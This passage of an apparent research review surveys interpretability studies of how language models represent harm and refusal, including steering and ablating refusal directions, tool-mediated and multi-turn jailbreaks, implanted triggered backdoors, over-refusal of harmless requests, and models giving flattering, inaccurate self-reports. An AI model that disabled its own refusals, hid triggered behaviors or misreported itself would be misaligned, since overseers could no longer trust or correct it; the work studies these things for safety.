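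The fine-tuning seems to have weakened the connection between judging harm and declining. A second measurement supports this, but also shows that the change at the end of the prompt was incomplete. At that position, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activation for accepted harmless instructions from the average for harmful instructions that the models now accepted. Adding this difference to the activations for harmless requests still caused refusals, though slightly fewer as the number of training examples grew. So some of what normally leads to a refusal remained even when the fine-tuned models complied.

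The experiment used a few hundred examples of one kind, which is little compared with the training that produces a chat model. It shows that a model can stop refusing without losing its harm signal, but not that the signal would survive longer or broader training.

### A classifier built on the harm signal

If the harm signal stays accurate when refusal goes wrong, it should detect the model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier, Latent Guard, that averages a request's harm score over all the layers and labels it harmful if the average is positive. The classifier needs only a small set of examples to find the two centers. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's classifier. The table shows accuracy on the mismatched requests.

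| Model | Requests | Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harmless but refused | 100.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful but accepted | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless but refused | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmful but accepted | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | Harmless but refused | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Harmful but accepted | 54.6% | 59.4% |

Latent Guard did better in five of the six rows, but it missed about 41% of accepted harmful requests in Llama 3 and 45% in Qwen2, where it did worse than Llama Guard 3. This qualifies the clustering result, because although accepted harmful requests looked harmful on average at the end of the instruction, a large share of them in these two models did not.

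Some inputs that get past refusal leave the model's judgment of harm intact. On three kinds of such input in each of three models, Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Its largest loss was on Qwen2, where it scored 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 scored 91.4%.

It did much worse on text unlike the examples used to compute its centers. On ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe inputs and the Llama 3 version 31.7%, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7%, but it classified only 35.3% of safe inputs as safe. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version identified 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same category, the Qwen2 version identified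 94.1%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrow set of examples and note that Llama Guard 3 was trained on far more data. The quick improvement suggests that the activations already contained information about sexual content, but not along the direction computed from the original examples. This fits the differences in harm directions between categories. Llama 2's harm directions were the most similar to one another, and its classifier also generalized best on the OpenAI dataset. The failures are evidence against a single harm signal for every kind of harmful text.

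### Tests in other models

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. So a single average similarity, like the one for Llama 2, can hide layers where the two directions nearly coincide.

The separation at the end of the prompt also varied across model families. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma, while Mistral and Qwen had more overlap. The overlap in Qwen is hard to reconcile with the similarities of only 0.05 to 0.17 that Chua and colleagues also report through most layers of Qwen2.5 7B. The comparison across families used only the layers that their selection rule picked.

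A second pair of harmfulness and refusal directions, computed from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers, had a similarity of 0.27 at layer 27 in Llama 3.1 8B but 0.69 in Qwen2.5 7B. Once Qwen has started to answer, the two signals are much less distinct.

If harmless requests sometimes trigger refusals because the signals for harm and refusal disagree, making them agree should reduce those refusals. Chua and colleagues trained models so that both signals would activate on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests containing words such as "kill", the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 9.1% to 2.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised the rates to 23.9% and 33.9%. But Llama's rate rose slightly on another test of unnecessary refusals, from 7.4% to 8.1%. The new training also penalized drift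 from the original model on harmless requests, which could account for some of the improvement.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied whole conversations in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The harm signal separated harmful from harmless conversations more clearly in later turns, and it was only weakly aligned with a direction related to refusal. But they computed the refusal-related direction from the difference between conversations that did and did not end in a harmful answer, and they call it a proxy for refusal. Their result is consistent with the view that judging harm and declining are separate, but it doesn't test that view directly.

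Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, complicate the idea that refusal forms at the end of the prompt. They ran Qwen2.5 3B on "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", copied activations from the bomb run into the cake run, and checked whether the model refused to discuss the cake. The effect was strongest in the middle layers at the token right after the harmful word. It then weakened and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. Across 40 pairs of requests, the effect also peaked just after the harmful word.

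Hu and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal at this early point. But in "How to make a bomb?", the token after "bomb" is the question mark, which is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal. The experiment would have given the same result if copying that activation transferred a judgment of harm, which later layers turned into a refusal. Hu and colleagues measured only whether the model refused, so their method cannot distinguish the two accounts. Adding the reply inversion task could distinguish them, because a copied harm judgment should make the model reply "Certainly".

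Evidence from a model's weights (its parameters) also supports some separation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies the weights that matter for producing harmful text, for detecting harmful requests and for explaining why a request is harmful, and finds that the three sets barely overlap. This is a different division from the one between judging and declining. The paper also reports that, after aggressive removal of weights involved in refusal, Qwen2.5 14B gave wrong explanations of why requests were harmful, citing things like spelling errors or cost. Either the harm judgment shares some weights with refusal, or the removal was crude enough to damage both.

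### Limits of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues call their paper an "existence proof" that the two signals can be separate in a language model, and they leave open whether the same holds in larger models. Chua and colleagues partly address this question by scoring how cleanly the directions separate at each layer. The scores in Llama 3.1 70B followed nearly the same pattern as in the 8B model. But this is evidence about geometry, and no one has shown that the reply inversion task gives the same result at 70 billion parameters.

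The models that Zhao, Park, Chua and Hu studied also answer without long written reasoning, so their findings, like the single-direction results, may not carry over to reasoning models.

Results from one copy of a model may not hold for another copy trained the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 models of 1 billion parameters and measured how often each one failed to refuse the same harmful prompts. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. When the models were pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811. Which harmful requests a model accepts therefore depends partly on chance in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues relied on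 harmful requests that models accepted to separate harm from refusal, and they tested one copy of each model.

Zhao and colleagues also tested only harmful requests that the developers' rules forbid and harmless requests that the rules allow, including some that the model mistakenly refused. They did not test requests that are harmless but forbidden, such as a question about a competitor's products when a shop has banned that topic. At the end of the instruction, a signal for "this could hurt someone" would therefore have grouped the requests in the same way as a signal for "this is not allowed". The reply inversion task favors the harm interpretation because its question is about harm, but they did not ask the models whether a request was permitted.

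## The view that refusal has many internal parts

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. An assistant may be unable to open a file, the user may have left out half of the question, or the question may assume that the assistant had a childhood. If a single direction carried the decision to decline, it should be the same in all of these cases. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

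### Eleven directions

They computed 11 directions by difference in means, each from 32 requests that a model shouldn't simply answer and 32 ordinary ones. Six of the directions concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Four concern requests that the model can't properly answer, because they treat it as a person, need an ability it lacks, leave out necessary information, or have no definite answer. The last is labelled over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. But it was computed from unsafe requests and harmless ones with similar wording, so it may be another safety direction.

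In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and for missing information had a similarity of only 0.13. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and policy and one for unanswerable requests. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions recomputed from other requests of the same kind had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

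The directions might still track the subjects of the requests rather than the model's reasons for declining them. Joad and colleagues found that each kind of request covered many subjects. They also rewrote the requests behind some directions to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered Gemma along the new directions. When they rewrote safety requests to ask for things the model can't do, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings had no such effect, and the remaining three added only 4 to 7 refusals of the intended kind. These results weakly support their view that the directions mostly track the reason for declining.

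### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues next steered the models along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The unsteered models refused half of each set. At the strength used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe steering as a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together, whichever direction they used.

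However, differences between the directions' effects are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, and clearer at lower steering strengths. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that Gemma refused when steered along four of the directions.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 29 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
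| General safety | 25 | 59 | 99 | 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 24 | 38 | 66 | 97 |
| Missing information | 20 | 38 | 47 | 88 |

Much of this is a difference in how strong the steering has to be. At strength 30, the advice direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 82% of harmless ones, close to the 98% and 88% that the missing-information direction produced at strength 100. The trade-off therefore looks similar across directions, as Joad and colleagues claim, but the same strength has different effects in different directions. The figures also don't fit the stated starting point, because if Gemma refused half of the harmless requests before steering, weak steering toward refusal should not have cut that to 20–29%.

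The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced only refusals that cited the model's nature or its inability to act. The direction for missing information mostly produced complaints that the request was unclear (76%), and the direction for inappropriate topics produced only refusals on safety grounds. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, safety was the most common reason given with 9 of the 11 directions.

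### How one control can hide several parts

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the directions share. For each kind of request, they ranked the features by how much more often each one activated on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless requests it answered. Steering along the average direction of the top 10 features also raised refusal and over-refusal together, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

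They describe a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of specialized ones, such as features for dated stock tips or for requests to draw a landscape. At one layer of Gemma, 893 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. About 280 more ranked in the top 1,000 for some kinds but not all, so at this cutoff the core is larger than the tail. These lists are long enough that many of their features may barely distinguish refused from answered requests, and near-ties could inflate the overlap. The labels are also unstable. One shared feature was labelled "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on requests the model was unable to fulfil.

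Different directions can behave alike because they share a part. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first makes the model decline, the second makes it cite harm, and the third makes it cite its own limits. Let the safety direction be (1, 1, 0) and the direction for impossible requests be (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, which is typical of the pairs in Gemma. Adding either direction raises the first number by 1, so both raise the refusal rate equally, and only the wording differs. An experimenter who counted only refusals would see a single control and miss the effects of the second and third numbers.

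Ablation can reveal the difference. Suppose a safety refusal has the activation (2, 2, 0) and a refusal of an impossible request has (2, 0, 2), where the first coordinate is the push to decline. Removing the component along the safety direction, (1, 1, 0), turns the first activation into (0, 0, 0), which ends the refusal. It turns the second into (1, −1, 2), which leaves half of the push to decline.

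In Gemma, Joad and colleagues removed one direction computed from a single set of safety prompts. This ended 96% of the refusals on safety and policy grounds but only 25% of the refusals of unanswerable requests. In Qwen 7B, the figures were 92% and 76%. Gemma's refusals therefore seem to have more separate parts than Qwen's, so one account of refusal may not fit all models.

Other ablation results are harder to interpret. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions ended at most 14% of all refusals. Joad and colleagues take this poor transfer between kinds of refusal as a sign that the kinds differ. But the directions also failed on their own kind of refusal, so the result may only show that these particular directions weren't necessary for refusal. They also report that removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 70–87% of refusals in the three models, and they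 take this as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed results, however, those figures belong to other sets of prompts, and the evenly mixed sets averaged only 27–46%.

### Similar across harms, different across reasons

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were more alike across categories of harm than harmfulness directions were. This need not conflict with the low similarities that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma, because Joad and colleagues varied the reason for declining, whereas Zhao and colleagues varied the harm in the request and the model declined for the same broad reason in every category.

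The results mostly agree where the categories overlap. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics had similarities of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another, though the general safety direction had similarities of only 0.65 to 0.73 with those three. The low values come mostly from pairs that mix a safety refusal with a refusal of an unanswerable request. Some of the remaining differences could reflect the harmfulness of the requests rather than refusal, because each safety direction was found by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones.

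Joad and colleagues ran a cleaner test by holding harm fixed. They computed one direction by comparing harmful requests that Gemma refused with harmful requests that it answered, and another by making the same comparison for harmless requests. If the same internal state produced both kinds of refusal, the two directions should be close. Their average similarity was 0.28. The direction for harmless requests was less stable than the other, which lowers the figure somewhat, but repeated estimates of it still had a similarity of 0.77 with each other. Gemma may therefore not be doing the same thing internally when it wrongly refuses a harmless request as when it refuses a harmful one.

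*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it took more components to account for 80% of the variation in activations for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This is weak evidence that refusal itself has extra parts, because the variation includes everything that differs between the requests, such as their topics.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked how many directions in a model can control refusal of harmful requests. They searched for these directions with gradient descent, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it toward a goal. The goal was a vector that causes refusals when added and stops them when removed, and whose removal leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged.

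The directions they found had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without intervention, 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction removed and 56.7 with the new one removed. So part of the loss in truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from other information mixed into the difference-in-means direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal. In two dimensions, a cone with edges (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains every mixture of the two with no negative weights, such as (1, 1) and (3, 1). If it is a refusal cone, steering along any of these directions would produce refusals, even though the edges are perpendicular. If a single direction controlled refusal, only vectors close to that direction would have this effect.

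They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and more of them worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions stopped at four. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their longer activation vectors leave more room for distinct directions.

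A cone doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms, because all its directions could feed the same later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether directions work independently. Perpendicular directions can fail this test, because later layers may make one depend on the other. Suppose an activation is (2, 3), where the numbers are its components along two perpendicular directions, and the next layer adds the first number to the second. The second number normally becomes 5, but if an experimenter first sets the first number to 0, the second stays at 3.

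They found that in real models, removing a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means made the activations of later layers align less with the difference in means, and the reverse was also true. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer.

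A search under this constraint still found several directions that controlled refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together ended more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more ended more than removing the difference-in-means direction. If they had all been versions of one direction, removing more of them should have added little. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect.

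This is the best evidence that refusal of harmful requests has more than one part, because it does not mix safety refusals with other kinds. But independence here means unchanged alignment at the last token of the prompt, and nobody has traced separate circuits. The search also optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues note may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Searching for vectors that control refusal may also turn up some that the model itself rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing a prompt's text could reduce the activations' alignment with one of the independent directions.

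### The same request through a tool

The parts involved in refusal may also depend on how a model would carry out a request. Many assistants can call tools, such as a program that sends an email or edits a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting with tools. All eight refused less often with tools. The researchers wanted to know whether the models had stopped recognizing the harm or had stopped acting on that recognition.

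A harm direction computed from conversations still separated harmful from harmless requests in the tool setting, with an AUROC of 76–91%, and directions computed in the tool setting also worked on conversations. But directions from the two settings had similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71, while directions computed twice from the same setting had similarities of at least 0.94.

The experimenters then tested neurons, the small units inside a layer that compute its update. For each setting, they picked the neurons that contributed relatively more to the harm signal there than in the other setting, and replaced their activity with its average on harmless requests. In the seven models with a standard architecture, this weakened the harm signal in that setting more than replacing the activity of the other setting's neurons did. The same test on attention heads showed no consistent difference. The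 two settings therefore seem to share information about harm but represent it with partly different neurons.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that, for requests with the same strength of harm signal, models were less likely to refuse in the tool setting, especially when the signal was weak. This fits the view that judging harm and refusing are separate, and it suggests that the connection between them isn't fixed. Part of the drop in refusals appeared as soon as the prompt described the tools, even with an instruction to answer in ordinary prose.

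Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. First, the prompts for the two settings were worded differently, and the experimenters used an AI judge to assess compliance in conversations but checked for the relevant tool calls in the tool setting. Second, they measured harm and refusal at the same position, just before the answer, where a harm signal may already contain some of the decision to refuse. They found the two directions closely aligned wherever they could estimate both, whereas Zhao and colleagues, who measured each at a different position, found them nearly perpendicular in Llama 2.

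### The case for one direction as a summary

Those who think one direction adequately summarizes refusal can accept most of these findings, because their claim that one direction is enough to control refusal allows for other directions that could also control it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by defining a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably control it. Each added direction should improve control up to that number, after which more directions should help little or not at all.

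One study tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough to cause or stop them, and adding more brought little improvement. Three methods of computing directions gave comparable control. These results agree with Arditi and colleagues. They are also compatible with the cones, which can contain many directions that each suffice on their own. The result from Gemma 2 2B, where removing several independent directions worked better than removing one, is harder to reconcile with these findings, though the models and the methods of finding directions differed.

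A single direction is therefore useful for predicting what an intervention on safety refusals will do, but it explains less about how a model decides to refuse, because several earlier processes may feed into a direction that controls every safety refusal.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues also found a limit to the single control when they told the models in the prompt to refuse every request. Under this instruction, Qwen2.5 3B, for example, declined to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal, and the directions for safety refusals did not fully cover it. A boundary set by an instruction may therefore work differently inside a model from one set by safety training.

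But the safety directions came from harmful and harmless prompts, while the general ones came from harmless questions followed by either a refusal or a helpful answer. The general directions may therefore reflect the wording of a finished refusal rather than the state that led the model to refuse. Computing both kinds at the same point, before the answer begins, would show how much of the difference between them comes from the method.

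## The view that models know their own rules and can state them

After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, the model still generated a statement that it would reject a request for firebomb instructions. A model's stated limits can therefore differ from its behavior, and even when they match, the model may only be repeating descriptions of AI assistants from its training text.

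One way around this problem is to teach a model a habit that AI assistants don't usually have and then ask about it, so that an answer based on general knowledge of AI assistants would be wrong. Betley and colleagues reported in early 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe such habits, although no training example described them. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of those experiments to find out how small a change to a model is enough to produce this ability.

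### Three trained habits

Gemma 2 9B learned to make risky economic choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain one. Qwen2.5 Coder 32B learned to write insecure software, for example C code that leaks memory. Gemma 2 27B learned a game in which it had to get another person to say a target word without saying the word or making its aim obvious. The target was "ring" in one version and "spring" in another.

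The experimenters then asked the models about themselves. The coding model had to say whether it writes secure or insecure code, and the risk model rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 100. The word-game model had to pick, from a list of ten, the word it was trained to get the user to say, or name a movie with that word in the title.

Instead of retraining all of a model's weights, Bozoukov and colleagues trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the fixed originals. Their smallest adapter changes one weight matrix, W, in one layer. If x is the input to that matrix, the output becomes

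Wx + α(a · x)b

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and α is a fixed scale. The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only push the output along the direction b. How far it pushes can depend on the input.

The table shows the share of answers that matched the trained habit.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
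|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Minimal adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One vector, extracted from the adapter's effect | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| One vector, trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The minimal adapter did about as well as the large one on risky choices and insecure code, and somewhat worse in the word game. Its figures come from whichever layer worked best in each setting, which biases them slightly upward. Bozoukov and colleagues give no rate for the models before fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show how much the training added.

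For the last two rows, the experimenters removed the adapter and steered the original model with a single vector, which recovered most or all of the effect. The minimal adapter could only push along one direction, so it isn't surprising that one direction was enough. It is more informative that the push could have the same strength for every input.

Bozoukov and colleagues also trained copies of the Qwen model on risky choices and insecure code and compared the resulting vectors, whose cosine similarities were between −0.27 and 0.19. Removing the insecure-code component from the risk vectors left the rate of accurate self-description at 0.92 or higher. Steering with the vector from the other habit gave rates of only 0.10 to 0.22. These lower rates are also a rough estimate of how often a model gives the matching answer without the relevant training.

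They conclude that self-awareness has no common representation, and that models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each context. The vectors are weak evidence for this. Each one captures whatever fine-tuning changed, a preference for risk in one case and a habit of insecure coding in the other, and there is little reason to expect those to overlap. If the models answer questions about themselves with machinery they already had, fine-tuning would not have needed to change it, and it would not appear in either vector.

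### Fine-tuning as a constant push

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why such small changes are enough. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of what it learned in fine-tuning to answer questions unlike any of the training examples. For instance, a model that learns the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities may then be able to say which city it is. Another example is a model describing a habit after training only on examples of it.

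They trained adapters on Gemma 3 12B that could push along as many as 64 directions. They then compared what an adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example about a choice of lotteries with what it added at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the additions in both texts lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1.

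The experimenters also got accurate self-descriptions by adding a single vector to the original model, without any adapter. For a model trained to make safe choices, the words that aligned best with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Russian words for reduction, although "clarinet" was also in the top ten.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that it uses them in many later computations, including those for choosing between lotteries and answering questions about preferences. Fine-tuning produces a vector that pushes activations toward such a concept, which shifts both the model's choices and its self-description. On this account, the model doesn't need to infer its self-description from its own behavior.

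The vector isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the concept, though. In a task about numerical functions, training runs that differed only in random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so quite different vectors can have the same effect.

Neither Bozoukov nor Wang draws a conclusion about boundaries, but their results show that a model can report a tendency and do not yet show that it represents a boundary. A constant push creates a tendency, such as making the model more inclined to take risks whatever the input. A boundary is conditional, because the model must decline some requests and answer others. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B, which is a constant push toward declining, the model refused to discuss yoga. The habits that the models described accurately were also close to unconditional.

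One experiment complicates this inference by showing that a constant push can produce a conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. Adding one fixed vector at the last token of every prompt produced this behavior almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They suspect that attention supplies the condition. The vector may make the last token attend to something that the trigger happens to carry, and copying that information pushes the model toward risk, so the push occurs only when the trigger is present. When they restored the last token's original attention pattern in all layers, the trigger stopped working, which supports this explanation.

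But the models that learned this conditional behavior couldn't report it. When asked whether they had such a trigger, they did worse than the untrained model. This was true of both the adapters and the vectors, so the failure wasn't specific to adding a constant vector. Betley and colleagues had found better results, and the failure here may partly reflect the choice of model or training set-up. Still, in these experiments the models accurately described a uniform habit but not the conditional one.

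### Training models to predict themselves

In the earlier paper *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested self-knowledge by giving a model a prompt and asking it to predict some property of its answer without writing the answer first. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should say that the second character of its answer would be "u".

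Without training, models were poor at predicting their own answers, and mostly did about as well as always guessing the most common one. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. But a model might learn from those examples what its answers tend to look like, as any observer could. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same facts about the first and compared the two. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Since each model was better than the other at predicting itself, a difference in general ability doesn't explain the results. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%, so the gap remained.

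In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on another model's answers, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked to predict.

This would also explain where the method failed. The models could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character, perhaps because a whole review or story is too long to simulate before writing it. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user challenged it. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

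The successes involve single, short answers, such as the next animal in a list. A model that could simulate its reply to one request might know that it would decline that request but be unable to say what kinds of requests it declines.

### Adapters that draw out hidden behavior

More recently, researchers have trained models to describe habits they don't mention by default. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used seven copies of Qwen3 14B, each with a different hidden behavior. One answered in French only when the prompt contained a rare string of characters. Another added poisonous ingredients only to fish recipes. An eighth copy had only ordinary training, as a control.

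For each model, the researchers computed the difference between its average activation on its own fine-tuning prompts and its average on ordinary prompts. They then trained an adapter to answer general questions that mentioned neither the behavior nor its trigger, such as whether anything was unusual about how the model responds. The training objective rewarded activations that aligned with this difference, and a second term kept the answers in ordinary English, so that the French model would describe its habit instead of answering in French.

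Unlike an activation verbalizer, the adapter makes the model answer questions about itself. But training keeps the activations near a direction computed from the behavior's data, so the method resembles steering as much as questioning. The reports collapsed without the part of the training that aligned the activations, and also when a random direction replaced the behavior's direction.

Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions and collected five answers to each. A question counted as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the behavior. Their method's average hit rate was 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one adapter on many models with known habits and then applies it to new ones. The earlier method's scores also varied widely, from 1.00 on a model that inserted French phrases into English replies to 0.00 on one that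 switched to French entirely.

False reports were common with both methods. With the new adapters, 29% of all answers described a distinctive behavior that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for Introspection Adapters. An automatic judge produced these figures, and when independent raters relabelled the answers, the improvement fell to a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The training questions may encourage false reports, since they come with prepared openings in which the model has already agreed that something about its replies is unusual.

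To check whether the adapters describe what the model learned or only its fine-tuning data, the researchers trained adapters for the French-switching model at several points during its training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the habit, and above 0.50 once it reliably switched to French after the trigger. The data were the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned.

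The scoring mostly didn't require the models to report the condition, so it is less clear whether they could. A report from the French-switching model counted as correct if it said that the model writes in French instead of English, even if it left out the string that triggers the switch. The model with the poisoned recipes only had to say that it gives harmful or dangerous advice. These are again descriptions of tendencies, even though the behaviors were conditional.

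### The same question about AI agents in general

Implanted habits are a special case, so whether ordinary models can describe their own behavior is a separate question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations, which covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, caving to pressure from users, cheating for points, misuse of tools, lying, blackmail and similar harms, and two aspects of how an airline assistant keeps to its policy. The twelve model entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each tested both with and without written reasoning.

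Each evaluation measures behavior under several conditions. In the test of caving to pressure, the conditions are school and university subjects, and the experimenters measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject after the user disagreed. They asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the measured rates. If the model gave the same prediction for every subject, it scored zero.

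When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behavior. The correlation rose to +0.19 when they could also see their own measured rates under other conditions, and to +0.24 when they saw the exact questions from the evaluation. This could suggest that models have some self-knowledge but need enough detail to apply it.

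The controls point to a different explanation. Blandfort and Pawar asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also used the average of the other models' predictions about themselves as a prediction for the model in question.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description | Given the exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
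| The other models, about themselves | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The models' predictions about themselves had the lowest correlation in both columns. With the exact questions, the difference between asking about the model and asking about agents in general was within the margin of error, so the generic question wasn't clearly better, but there was no sign that asking about the model itself helped. The average measured behavior of the other models had a correlation of +0.53, higher than any form of asking.

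A model with special knowledge of itself should give answers that predict its own behavior better than that of other models. But the answers predicted other models' behavior nearly as well (a correlation of +0.25, against +0.27 for the model's own behavior). Models also had no advantage in making predictions from their own records, since Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same records (+0.28 against +0.19).

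Blandfort and Pawar found a small signal that general knowledge might not explain. After they removed what the other models' behavior could predict, the models' answers about the exact questions still correlated at +0.12 with their own behavior, mostly because of the tests of bias and of caving to pressure. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the models could have understood the questions in ways that the other models' average behavior didn't capture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

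The larger models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting their own behavior, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement with scale.

### Stating a rule instead of predicting behavior

Asking a model about itself did reliably make its answers more flattering. On six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when given a description of the evaluation and by 9 points when given the exact questions. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less certain than their main findings.

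The effect was strongest in how often models answered exactly zero. In a variant that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly 0%, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" prompts a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about typical assistants prompts an estimate of how often something happens. In one such estimate, a model reasoned that a typical assistant gives great weight to the user's confidence and predicted that the assistant would cave every time.

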